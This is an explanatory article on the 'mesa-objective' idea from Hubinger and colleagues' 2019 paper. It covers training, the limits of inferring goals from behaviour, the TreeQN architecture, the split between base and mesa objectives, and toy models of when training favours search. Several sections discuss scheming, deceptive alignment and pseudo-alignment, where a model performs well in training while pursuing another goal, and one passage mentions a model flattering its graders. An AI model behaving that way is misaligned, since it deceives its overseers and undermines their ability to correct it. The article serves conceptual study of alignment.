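# The mesa-objective: the claim that trained networks contain a represented goal

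## Training, search and objectives: the terms of the dispute

A mesa-objective is the objective that a trained AI model uses in a search of its own, as opposed to the objective that its developers used to train it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They claimed that a neural network might encode a goal that guides what it does and may differ from anything its developers wrote down. Much of the later argument about whether advanced AI systems could deceive the people who train them starts from this claim or a weaker version of it. Researchers still disagree about whether the claim is true of real networks, and about how much of it the arguments about deception depend on.

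### How training shapes a network

A neural network consists of many simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, its weight, and nobody sets the weights by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model makes mistakes on examples and the learning algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. The algorithm needs a numerical measure of performance, which often comes from a loss function that measures how far the model's output is from the output the developers wanted. For a language model in its first stage of training, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction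 that lowers it. It repeats this for many examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, its environment responds, and a reward function scores the result. It might give one point for reaching a door or for writing a computer program that passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers of general-purpose models first train them on enormous collections of text, images or audio, and later apply reinforcement learning with rewards based on human preferences or automatic checks of answers in mathematics and code.

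Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. A policy can be a list with one instruction per situation, or a long computation that runs afresh every time. Textbooks in the field also talk of goals. "A reward signal defines the goal of the agent," according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). This usage is ordinary and harmless in engineering, but it can mislead here because it conflates the score that shaped the policy with whatever the finished policy aims at, if it aims at anything. Once training ends, the developers can delete the reward function and the policy will go on acting exactly as before.

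Training also covers only some of the situations a model will meet, and researchers call the difference between the situations in training and those in use distributional shift. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red. It earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so the reward cannot be used to distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to a door or to a red object, and its perfect record in training is not enough to predict which.

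### A route-finder and a lookup table

Suppose a delivery firm wants a program that directs a van to the railway station. The town has a depot, a bridge, a market and the station. Driving takes 2 minutes from the depot to the bridge, 3 from the bridge to the station, 4 from the depot to the market, 2 from the market to the station, and 3 between the bridge and the market.

One program, the route-finder, holds a map with these times. Given the van's position, it lists every route to the station that visits no place twice, adds up the minutes, and returns the route with the lowest total. From the depot it has four candidates:

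| Route from the depot | Minutes |
|---|---|
| bridge, station | 5 |
| market, station | 6 |
| bridge, market, station | 7 |
| market, bridge, station | 10 |

This is a search algorithm. It generates candidates, a scoring function ranks them, and the ranking settles the output. (On a map of any size a practical program would skip most of the candidates, because their number explodes, but it would still compare some of them by a score.)

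The other program is a lookup table with three entries, which send the van from the depot to the bridge, from the bridge to the station, and from the market to the station. It contains no map or travel times and makes no comparisons. A programmer may have run the route-finder once and copied out the answers, or someone may have tried entries at random and kept those that got the van to the station soonest. Either way, the two programs give the same directions from every starting place, so they are the same policy.

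The route-finder and the table respond differently when something changes. If a flood closes the road from the bridge to the station and a programmer corrects the map, the route-finder returns the market route, which takes 6 minutes. The table still directs the van over the bridge to the flooded road. The route-finder would make the same mistake with an outdated map, so search alone is not enough. If the bridge starts to charge a toll and the firm now wants the cheapest route instead of the fastest, a programmer can add the toll to the map and change the one line of the route-finder that scores routes, without changing the procedure that lists them. No line in the table represents time or money, so the programmer has to check every entry against the new aim.

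A larger table could also produce flexible behavior, so such behavior does not prove search. The table would have an entry for each starting place under each combination of open and closed roads. Five roads give 32 combinations, so three starting places would require 96 entries, and the table would then match the route-finder whichever roads flooded. The problem with tables is their size, since each additional road doubles the number of entries. A network that handles far more situations than it could store must contain something more compact than a table, but that need not be search. A rule like "take whichever road points most nearly toward the station" works in many towns without comparing whole routes.

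### Reading an objective off behavior

An observer who cannot inspect a system's program can still watch what the system does and try to infer its purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning formalizes this by reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces behavior from a reward function. It starts from observed behavior and infers the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) proposed it partly as a way to find out what reward a natural system is optimizing. The paper also noted a difficulty, which is that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

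*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives three reasons why an agent's behavior may not identify its reward function. First, a constant reward fits any behavior, because an agent that finds everything equally rewarding has no reason to prefer one action over another. Second, changing the units of reward, or adding the same amount everywhere, doesn't affect behavior. Third, two objectives that really do differ can recommend the same actions in a particular environment. For example, if an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, x may be the only rewarding square, or another square, y, may also be rewarding and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. If the agent heads for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, then y was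 rewarding too.

They call this last kind of ambiguity experimental. They prove that an observer who can design any environment can remove it, and that the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In their simulations on ten-by-ten grids, where the best square was worth 10, even the best attempt to infer the rewards from a single maze was off by more than 5 on some square.

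All this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption. They model an agent as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π, and has to find a pair with p(R) = π. The trouble is that for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that makes them fit. The van, for example, fits at least these descriptions:

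- it wants short journeys and plans well;
- it wants long journeys and plans so perversely that it always picks what is worst by its own lights;
- it wants nothing, and its planner outputs these routes whatever the reward;
- it wants, at each place, to take precisely the turning that it does take.

More observation will not help, because each description already predicts everything the van does, in any town. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favoring simpler descriptions would not rule out the silly ones either. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates a description, and argue that by this measure the degenerate descriptions are among the simplest, while the sign-flipped one is about as simple as the sensible one. (The argument needs a "reasonable" programming language, which has no settled definition.) They conclude that an observer must make assumptions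 about the agent's rationality or its aims that no observation can provide.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that several reward functions typically remain consistent with the data even when the data are infinite, but notes that this is often harmless because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome in a given application. That reasoning is fair for a fixed application but less reassuring under distributional shift, where two objectives that agreed throughout training can lead to different behaviour, as with the agent in the red-door mazes. The results also concern only an observer who sees nothing but the policy. Someone who inspects the program and finds a line of code that adds up minutes has a different kind of evidence.

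### The question, and why scheming turns on it

The dispute is about whether a trained model has a goal inside it or people only describe it as having one. When we say that a route-finder "is minimizing travel time", we are describing a part of the program that someone could locate and alter, changing the routes. The same sentence is true of a lookup table in a weaker sense, because the table gives the routes that something minimizing travel time would choose. The description predicts both programs equally well until a flood changes which routes are fastest, since the table still gives the old ones.

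Training keeps whatever weights score well, and nobody decides whether the network will use a scoring function or stored responses. A large network might contain something like the route-finder, something like the table, a collection of rules of thumb, or different things for different tasks. So the question is partly empirical, about what the weights contain, and partly conceptual, about what they would have to contain for "goal" to be the right word.

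The 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* named the two positions goal realism and goal reductionism. Goal realism holds that goals are explanatorily fundamental, meaning that the model has a goal and this goal is a real internal cause of what it does. Goal reductionism holds that talk of goals only categorizes patterns of behavior. On this view, a model learns a collection of habits that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to summarize these as a goal. The essay argues for reductionism and presents the philosopher Daniel Dennett as an ally. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them is a good way to predict its behavior, a test that even a thermostat can pass.

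The dispute has practical importance because of scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word for an AI that understands how its developers are training it and performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A model that flatters its graders because flattery has earned reward misleads people, but it is not scheming in this sense. During training, both might behave just like a model that is honestly doing its job. The schemer differs in its reason for scoring well, which is that it has another goal and expects good scores to leave it better placed to achieve that goal.

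Carlsmith argues that training might well produce a schemer because a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming, whereas the goals that produce good performance without it are much more specific. This argument is strongest if training selects a goal and the goal then determines behavior. A reductionist denies that training makes such a selection. On this view, asking what a well-behaved model really wants is asking how it would behave in other situations, and the number of imaginable goals has no bearing on the answer. A model's bundle of habits might still include some very bad ones, but a reductionist would need a different argument for expecting them. Carlsmith assumes from the start that the AIs in question are goal-directed, meaning that they are well described as making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, and he says he does not think this assumption is innocuous.

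### Optimization daemons

The worry predates the 2019 vocabulary. The LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. The term "optimization daemons" spread through an article of the same name on the explanatory website Arbital, probably written in 2016. In early 2017 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote two posts on whether ideal or maximally efficient agents would have a problem with daemons. "Inner optimizer" was another name in use, according to the Alignment Forum's *mesa optimization*.

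Arbital's article suggests that a system optimized hard enough can become an optimizer itself, which it calls a daemon. For example, natural selection optimized DNA for replication, and in one case the DNA came to specify brains that could pursue their own ends. Humans are daemons of natural selection in this sense, and their ends at first correlated reliably with reproduction but later diverged from it. The article then describes a hypothetical advanced AI that heavily optimizes some system inside itself until a daemon emerges and takes over, wanting to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. One safeguard it lists is keeping the optimization too weak to create daemons, which, according to the article, seemed to be the case for all systems at the time.

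The article discusses at length the pressure that makes daemons emerge, but has very little on what they would look like inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues, in a footnote, call the framework potentially misleading and hope to replace it. They object that the term "daemon" grew out of discussions about humans and evolution, and so carries anthropomorphic connotations. They kept the comparison with evolution, but as an analogy that they did not expect to stand up to intense scrutiny. They replaced the daemon with the mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs a search, guided by an objective represented inside it.

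## 2019: what the definition of a mesa-optimizer says is inside a network

Hubinger and colleagues start from a distinction between a system's purpose, which is what some process optimized it to do, and its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every trained network has a purpose in this sense. A network has a goal only if it is an optimizer, and they define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that fits this definition, and the mesa-objective is the objective function it searches with. (*Mesa* is supposed to be the Greek opposite of *meta*: this optimizer sits one level below the training process that produced it, instead of one level above.)

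The definition combines several claims, and a network could satisfy only some of them. Later writers kept only some of the claims, so naming them separately is useful.

### The definition, clause by clause

Under the *structure commitment*, whether a model has an objective depends on its internal algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues say that whether a system is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure", not of its input-output behavior. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water in. Hubinger and colleagues treat image classifiers the same way. Gradient descent searched for weights that gave few errors, but the finished classifier generally doesn't perform a search.

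Abram Demski came up with the bottle cap in a conversation with Daniel Filan. In 2018 Filan used it against definitions on which a system optimizes for a quantity if there is more of that quantity than there would be if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. The cap passes that test. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adds cases in which a real optimizer fails it. Filan adapted them from thought experiments about moral responsibility, where a person freely does something that she would have ended up doing anyway. Suppose the delivery firm keeps a spare route-finder that switches on whenever the main one breaks. Removing the main program then makes the van's routes no worse, so by the test it is not optimizing for anything, even though it lists and scores routes all day.

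The *search commitment* is that the model generates or compares candidates, which can be "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar". The definition sets no minimum for how much comparing a system must do. Read loosely, it would count an image classifier as searching through possible outputs, because a classifier typically computes a number for each label and outputs the label with the highest number. What Hubinger and colleagues say about classifiers rules out that reading, so they presumably mean something closer to the route-finder, which works out candidates before it scores them. They do say that a tabular model, which learns the right output for every input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer.

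The *representation commitment* is that something inside the model encodes the objective used to score the candidates. In the route-finder, the line of code that adds up minutes does this. In a neural network, some set of weights would do it, or a pattern in the numbers that the units pass to one another while the network runs.

A network could encode an objective without pursuing it. For example, a model that predicts where taxi drivers will go may well encode what taxi drivers want. The definition therefore also needs the *use commitment*, that the encoded objective causes the network's choices, so its behavior in new situations follows that objective. The phrase "looking for those elements that score high" expresses this commitment, and Hubinger and colleagues repeat it when they describe the mesa-objective as the one "actively being used" in the model's optimization. They rely on it again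 when they argue that a model could know the base objective (the criterion its training process selects by) and still have a different objective of its own. Their account of deceptive alignment depends on this being possible.

Filan put a teasing version of this problem to Evan Hubinger in 2021 on the podcast AXRP. A bad programmer writes a program to get through a maze. It has a variable called my_utility, which favors the longest path, and another called my_maximizer, which holds a function that finds minimums. The program applies my_maximizer to my_utility and takes the shortest path. Filan asked what the program's mesa-objective was. Hubinger answered that it was the negative of my_utility, because the program minimizes. He warned that tools that revealed a network's variable names but not its implementation could badly mislead a researcher. The example resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's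 sign-flipped planner, except that here someone who can read the whole program can see both the utility and the optimizer and work out what they do together.

The *coherence commitment* is that a mesa-optimizer pursues one consistent objective rather than following a bundle of situation-specific habits. It is not part of the definition. Hubinger and colleagues introduce it a little later, when they suggest that a mesa-optimizer's behavior may look like "coherent attempts to move the world in a particular direction". They put their doubts about it in a footnote.

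### TreeQN, a network with a search built in

Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN, a system for playing video games, as an example of an optimizer made from a neural network. In *TreeQN and ATreeC*, Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) modified a standard design, the deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN turns the screen image into a list of numbers that encodes the situation. Its last layers then estimate how much reward will follow each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

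TreeQN replaces those last layers with a tree. A learned function takes the encoded situation and computes, for each action, an encoding of the next situation. Another learned function predicts the immediate reward. The network applies both again to each result until it has covered every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. In a box-pushing game with four moves, a tree of depth three covers 64 three-move sequences. A third learned function estimates the value of the situations at the tips, and the network passes these estimates back toward the root.

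In the simplest version, the value of an action is its predicted reward plus the value of the best follow-up, slightly discounted because it comes later. Say the discount factor is 0.9. If moving left earns nothing now but leads to a position worth 10, it is worth 9. If moving right earns 2 now and leads to a position worth 5, it is worth 6.5, and the agent goes left. (The actual network blends the branches, with more weight on the better ones, so that training can adjust all of them.)

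TreeQN seems to satisfy the definition by construction. It generates sequences of actions, has identifiable parts that predict their reward and value, and chooses actions based on those predictions. This design also improved scores. TreeQN had a higher average score than a comparable DQN on eight of nine Atari games. On Seaquest, TreeQN with a tree of depth one scored 9,302 points, while the DQN scored 3,465.

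But Farquhar and colleagues also looked inside the trained networks. The tree sometimes scored sensible sequences above poor ones, yet the agent frequently did not take the actions on the highest-scoring branch. This does not prove that the agent wasn't planning, since an agent that plans afresh at every step may have good reasons to change course. The training setup gives another reason to doubt that it planned. The researchers trained the reward predictor to match the game's actual rewards, which improved performance. They also tried training the imagined situations to match the real ones that followed, but dropped this because it brought no benefit. So nothing directly forced the "next situation" in the final networks' trees to correspond to the next situation in the game. They observe that one could equally view TreeQN as a method without a model of its environment, in which a repeating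 network replaces the ordinary last layers.

So even though programmers designed TreeQN to search, its architecture does not settle whether the network searches through plans or uses the tree for some other computation. That matters for the structure commitment, which makes being an optimizer a fact about the algorithm a system implements. Hubinger and colleagues used TreeQN only as a model of what training might produce unaided. They suggest that an ordinary DQN with enough capacity could learn a similar algorithm. Their suggestion also confirms that picking the action with the highest value does not count as search in their sense, since every DQN already does that.

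### From "explicitly represented" to "whatever criterion"

The wording of the representation claim varies within the 2019 paper. Hubinger and colleagues describe the objective function as "explicitly represented" in the introduction and "internally-represented" in the glossary. When they introduce the mesa-objective, they define it as "whatever criterion the mesa-optimizer is using to select between different possible outputs". They probably meant the same thing each time, but the three phrases imply different requirements for a network.

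"Risks from Learned Optimization" never defines "explicitly". The natural reading is that the objective has its own place in the model, where a researcher could find it, see what it scores highly, and change it. The search would then serve the new objective, as the route-finder does when a programmer changes the line that scores routes. This is a strong claim about a trained network, because nobody arranged its weights to be easy to interpret.

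A network could also represent an objective less tidily, spread over thousands of weights that also do other jobs. A researcher might then be able to decode the objective but not alter it without damaging something else.

The phrase "whatever criterion" sets an even weaker requirement. A version of the van's program could list the routes and compare them in pairs, each time keeping the route that is better on at least two of three counts (minutes, tolls and number of turns), until one route is left. This program searches and selects by a criterion, but no function in it scores the routes, so it is doubtful that it contains an objective function, explicit or otherwise.

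Only a mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective, and the definition of an optimizer requires explicit representation, so the requirement technically applies to the loose phrase too. But a reader who remembered only the loose phrase would come away with a much weaker claim. Hubinger leaned toward that weaker claim in the AXRP interview. Once a model searches through possibilities and selects among them by some criterion, he said, "that criterion has become an objective of sorts". He defended the claim that humans are mesa-optimizers on the same grounds, saying that people choose strategies according to what they are looking for, even though nobody can say exactly what human values are. The 2019 paper describes this more boldly as "the objective function stored in the human brain", but supports the phrase only with an analogy to evolution.

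### The base–mesa split

Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective in parallel with the mesa-objective, as the criterion that the base optimizer, usually gradient descent, uses to select between possible systems. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected total reward. The *base–mesa split* is the claim that the base objective and the mesa-objective are the same kind of thing and can match or differ.

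The reward function describes what training selected for, but a mesa-optimizer's own search may use a different objective, so understanding the reward function isn't enough to know what the agent is optimizing for. The base–mesa distinction thus corrected a common way of talking. For example, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning a reward function from human feedback and then training an agent on it, and listed among the advantages that "if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for".

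Because there are two objectives, building an AI that does what its developers want involves two problems. *Outer alignment* means getting the base objective to match the developers' intentions, and *inner alignment* means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Developers directly control the base objective, since they write it or train a model to provide it, but they don't directly control the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective gave good performance in training.

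Hubinger and colleagues express the relationship as two maximizations, one inside the other:

> θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ]
>
> where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

θ stands for all of the network's weights, π for a policy and E for an average over the situations the network meets. "Argmax" means the choice that maximizes the quantity after it. The lower line says that the model with weights θ adopts the policy that scores highest on its mesa-objective. The upper line says that training picks the weights whose policy scores highest on the base objective. O_mesa doesn't appear in the upper line because the mesa-objective affects the base optimizer's choice only through the resulting policy.

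The red-door mazes, where the base objective rewards reaching a door, show the consequence. Suppose training chooses among three networks that all search perfectly but score different things:

| What the network scores | Reaches a door when all doors are red | Reaches a door when doors are blue and other things are red |
|---|---|---|
| doors | always | always |
| red things | always | only by accident |
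| open space | rarely | rarely |

Training selects against the network that scores open space. It doesn't favor either of the other two, because their policies earn the same reward in every training maze. If training produces the one that scores red things, the result is pseudo-alignment, in which the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in general.

The lower line of the formula assumes, as Hubinger and colleagues state, that the mesa-optimizer computes an optimal policy for its objective. Real networks will not do this, and their mistakes can hide a mismatch between objectives. In another of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot has the mesa-objective of minimizing the total amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed. It cleans well because of this error and will stop if it learns that the dirt still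 exists. Optimal planning would rule this out, so the formula leaves out a case that the paper considers elsewhere. The upper line is an idealization too, since gradient descent moves in small steps and may never reach the best weights. The formula also treats θ as a single block, while the argument about risk relies on the further claim that a network's objective could change while its knowledge and planning ability stayed the same.

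Their analogy for the split is evolution, which Arbital's article had already used for daemons. They contrast humans, who search for ways to get what they want, with plants, which carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. The analogy fits the mesa side of the definition better than the base side. A training program contains a loss or reward function that someone can print out, but no part of evolution contains a description of fitness. If an optimizer must represent its objective explicitly, evolution is not an optimizer and so cannot be a base optimizer as the glossary defines it. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* starts from the 2019 definition and argues that people should be far more careful about using evolution as an analogy for the development of advanced AI.

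### The mesa-objective and the behavioral objective

Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system appears to pursue its *behavioral objective*. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behavior. They took the idea from Leike and colleagues, who described a "reward-result gap" between the reward function that developers supply and the one that the trained agent seems to be optimizing. Leike and colleagues attribute this gap to ordinary training failures, such as rewards that come too rarely or an agent that explores too little, so it can arise without a mesa-objective. A mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective is another possible cause.

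Any system has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap. To show that a suitable reward function exists for any behavior users might want, Leike and colleagues offered a trivial one, which rewards the agent if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of acceptable histories. Hubinger and colleagues apply the same construction to a bottle cap, giving it an objective worth 1 if it does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The cap achieves this objective perfectly wherever it is, so knowing that it does is uninformative.

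The formal version of the concept has the same weakness as inverse reinforcement learning, which cannot recover a single objective without added assumptions. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of related work. The informal version, an objective that the system appears to pursue, is enough for most of their argument.

Two mesa-optimizers with different objectives can behave identically. In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A network that maximizes button presses and a network that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. In the training data, the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, which is a clue that the developers are rewarding light. But training selects networks by their output, which is the same for both.

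A system can also have a clear behavioral objective and no mesa-objective. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level and plainly behaved as if they were trying to win. He guessed that they ran on a large collection of heuristics, with little search and no very coherent objective inside, and that they appeared to be trying to win because training had selected heuristics that won games. He admitted that he was speculating about the internals.

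Hubinger and colleagues hold that a system's mesa-objective, if it has one, determines its behavioral objective, because the base objective plays no further part once training ends. This reasoning is slightly incomplete, because the behavioral objective also depends on the system's beliefs. The cleaning robot that wants less stuff to exist looks to any observer like a robot that wants clean floors, as much because of its false belief about dirt as because of its mesa-objective.

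### The red-door maze with and without search

Suppose two networks trained on the red-door mazes both solve every training maze. The first, a searching network, contains a model of the maze. It generates paths, scores each one 1 if it ends at something red and 0 otherwise, and follows a path that scores 1. The second, a reactive network, has learned to turn toward red whenever red is in view and otherwise to keep the wall on its right. It never represents a path. By the 2019 definition, only the searching network has a mesa-objective, which is to reach something red, even though both networks behave the same way in every training maze.

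Suppose both networks are in a maze with a blue door and a red chair, and the chair is in plain view down a corridor. Both go to the chair. Seeing a network head competently for the wrong thing therefore doesn't show that it contains a search. For someone who wanted it to reach the door, the failure is equally bad whether or not it does.

The two networks behave differently when the layout changes. If the chair is out of view in the middle of the maze, behind walls that do not connect to the outer wall, the reactive network can follow the outer wall forever. The searching network will find the way in if its model of the maze is accurate. If the way in is through a locked gate and the key is in a far corner, a searching network that models keys and gates can plan a path that fetches the key first, even if no training maze required it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep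 pursuing its objective under distributional shift because it computes its behavior from that objective in each new situation.

A researcher might also try to tell the two networks apart by editing them. If she changes "red" to "green" in the function that scores paths, the searching network will head for green things as skillfully as before. But the reactive network also depends on color in just one place, the reaction that turns it toward red, and the same edit there would redirect it too. Successfully redirecting a network is therefore good evidence that it encodes and uses a target, but poor evidence that it searches. Even in this simple case, a network can meet the part of the definition about representing a target without meeting the part about search.

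We could know that a network is a mesa-optimizer without knowing whether it scores red things or doors, or whether its model of mazes works outside the kind it trained on. A large enough reactive network, like the enlarged lookup table, could also match the searching one in every possible maze. Knowing which one searches would then help predict only what happens when someone inspects, edits or retrains them.

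Filan asked Hubinger why anyone should define optimization by mechanism. He pointed out that gradient descent selects mostly on behavior and that nobody understood much about the insides of networks, so it might be easier to predict that training would yield systems that behave like optimizers. Hubinger agreed about gradient descent, but replied that many networks behave identically in training and differently afterwards, so something other than behavior must determine which of them training produces. This is the inductive bias of the training process, its built-in tendency to arrive at some solutions, such as simple ones, before others. To judge whether training favors optimizers, one has to know how simple an optimizer is, and that depends on what it looks like inside. This is a good reason for researchers forecasting the results of training to choose a mechanistic definition, but it is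 not evidence that real networks satisfy that definition, and Hubinger did not claim that it was.

### The authors' reservations

Hubinger and colleagues write that "there need not always be a mesa-objective," because training will not always produce a model that performs optimization. They use the neutral term "learned algorithm" for the general case. When Filan asked how often the networks of 2021 were mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea and guessed that most were not.

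They also concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. Without one, and with so little visible inside neural networks, it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer. They add that software for formally verifying the properties of networks could in principle check whether a model implements dangerous optimization, but only with a formal specification of optimization, which they did not have. Because the definition depends on a network's internal structure, the existence of mesa-optimizers was a matter of fact that nobody in 2019 could check. This is partly why the paper offers theoretical considerations instead of experiments.

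It is also unclear how much of a system's behavior has to come from search. Filan observed that he spends much of his day on autopilot and asked whether he was a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought he was, because people sometimes plan carefully and use the results to revise their habits, but not a central example. He added that someone who plans an evening and then plans moves in a game of Go is probably using the same machinery for both, and is a single optimizer that optimizes "for different things at different points". That may be right about people, but if the search criterion changes from one task to the next, a system can search without having one consistent aim, which makes it harder to speak of *the* mesa-objective.

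Footnote 7 of the paper (footnote 8 in another version) deals with this gap. Hubinger and colleagues ultimately worry about optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective". They assume that search gives a system enough structure that we should expect it to have coherent objectives. They call this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence.

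There are grounds for doubt about sufficiency. The program that compares the van's routes in pairs does search, and it may face these three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Route A beats B on minutes and turns, B beats C on minutes and toll, and C beats A on toll and turns. The order of the comparisons therefore determines the winner, which is C if the program starts with A and B, and A if it starts with B and C. No scoring of the three routes would reproduce these preferences. A system that gives every candidate a single number cannot have circular preferences at any one moment, so an explicit objective function does guarantee some coherence. It does not guarantee that the system will use the same function later or in a different kind of task.

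If search is not necessary either, the definition picks out the wrong class of systems for the purpose, because a model could pursue a coherent and unsafe objective without being a mesa-optimizer. Researchers soon took up that possibility. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, came to regret the emphasis on mechanism. More than a year after writing a shorter account of the same ideas, he recommended it on the Alignment Forum, where he posted as vlad m, partly because it played down the mechanism of optimization and treated the subject as goal-directedness. He had become increasingly convinced that "mesa-optimisation" was the wrong name for the paper's main concept, and said he would probably choose "learned goal-directedness" if he were naming it again.

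## 2019: how the risk argument uses a represented objective

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may produce a network that searches, and that the objective guiding the search may differ from the base objective. They also argue that a capable network with a different objective may behave well in training so that it can pursue that objective later. These claims rely on different assumptions, so someone could accept that networks search and still see no reason to expect this deceptive behavior.

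### Why training might produce search

Hubinger and colleagues measure an optimizer's work in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so narrowing 1,024 policies to one takes ten bits. They hypothesize that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. The base optimizer can do this work during training by tuning the network's responses, or the trained network can do it each time it runs by searching for a good action.

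Their toy model compares the two. Suppose an environment has N situations, each of which requires a completely distinct policy, and the base optimizer has P bits to spend. Building a network that can apply x bits of search costs f(x) bits, and the remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning. All N situations have to share the tuning, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

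> (P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that the base optimizer picks the x that makes this total largest.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. For example, if P = 1000 and f(x) = x², a small increase in x removes 2x/N bits of tuning from each situation for every bit of search it adds. The increase is worthwhile until x reaches N/2 or f(x) uses all 1000 bits, at x ≈ 31.6, whichever comes first.

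| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 60 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 1 |

Search makes almost no difference with two situations but nearly doubles the total with 60. In the 60-situation case, the base optimizer uses 900 of its 1,000 bits to build the search.

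Most of this result comes from the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. If half of the tuning instead helps in every situation and only the other half has to be divided up, the best x for 60 situations falls from 30 to about 1, and adding more situations never raises it above 1. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also posted this part of the paper online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where a commenter gave GPT-2 as a real case of shared tuning. That language model did well on many tasks with a single policy, predicting text.

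The model also assumes that search takes the same effort to build however many situations there are, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. Another commenter called this blatantly false for most optimizers. Some problems that are hard in general are easy when they have a special structure, and a practical search has to contain knowledge of that structure. A co-author conceded that the effort would vary, but still expected environments to differ mainly in how much optimization they need.

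The choice of f(x) = x² also assumes that a network can acquire search a little at a time. If any search at all required an extra 500 bits up front, search would be worthwhile only with 45 or more situations. Even then, gradient descent might fail to find it, because gradient descent moves in small steps that mostly improve performance immediately, and a search algorithm may be useless until a large part of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of *reachability*.

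The toy model only loosely supports the search commitment, since x could stand for any computation that narrows the options while the network runs. The Alignment Newsletter paired its summary of the paper with an essay by Abram Demski on systems that steer without comparing whole plans. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot try out every path to its target. It adapts to each flight by correcting its course, without needing to score candidate paths. The argument therefore needs more than run-time adaptation to establish an explicitly represented objective.

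The best programs for Go, chess and shogi in 2019 combined a trained network with a tree search that programmers had written by hand. Hubinger and colleagues took this as a reason to think that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn a similar search. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one reader disagreed and expected that a large enough set of learned heuristics could play chess well. An author replied that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for these games, was very good without its tree search but not superhuman, and that its network might be doing some search internally anyway.

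Another reader then invented a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of characters, and after each turn a function called SHA-256 scrambles the string. The first player wins if the string after ten turns, written in binary, begins with a 1. The scrambling leaves no usable pattern, so a player seems to have to try out the possibilities. The skeptical reader accepted the example but limited the claim about heuristics to "realistic" tasks, and admitted to not yet having a definition of those. How far training favors search depends on how much real tasks resemble this game. It also depends on whether a network can predict the results of its options. AlphaZero could do this perfectly because its programmers had given it the rules.

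### Short programs and fast programs

Training also tends to favor simple solutions, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that this makes search more likely. A route with 1,000 left-or-right choices takes 1,000 bits to write down, while a program that can find a path through any maze stays the same length however long the maze is. A base optimizer biased toward short programs might therefore find a mesa-optimizer even if the training environment contains only one maze. The delivery firm's route-finder has the same advantage over the lookup table, which doubles in size with each additional road that might flood.

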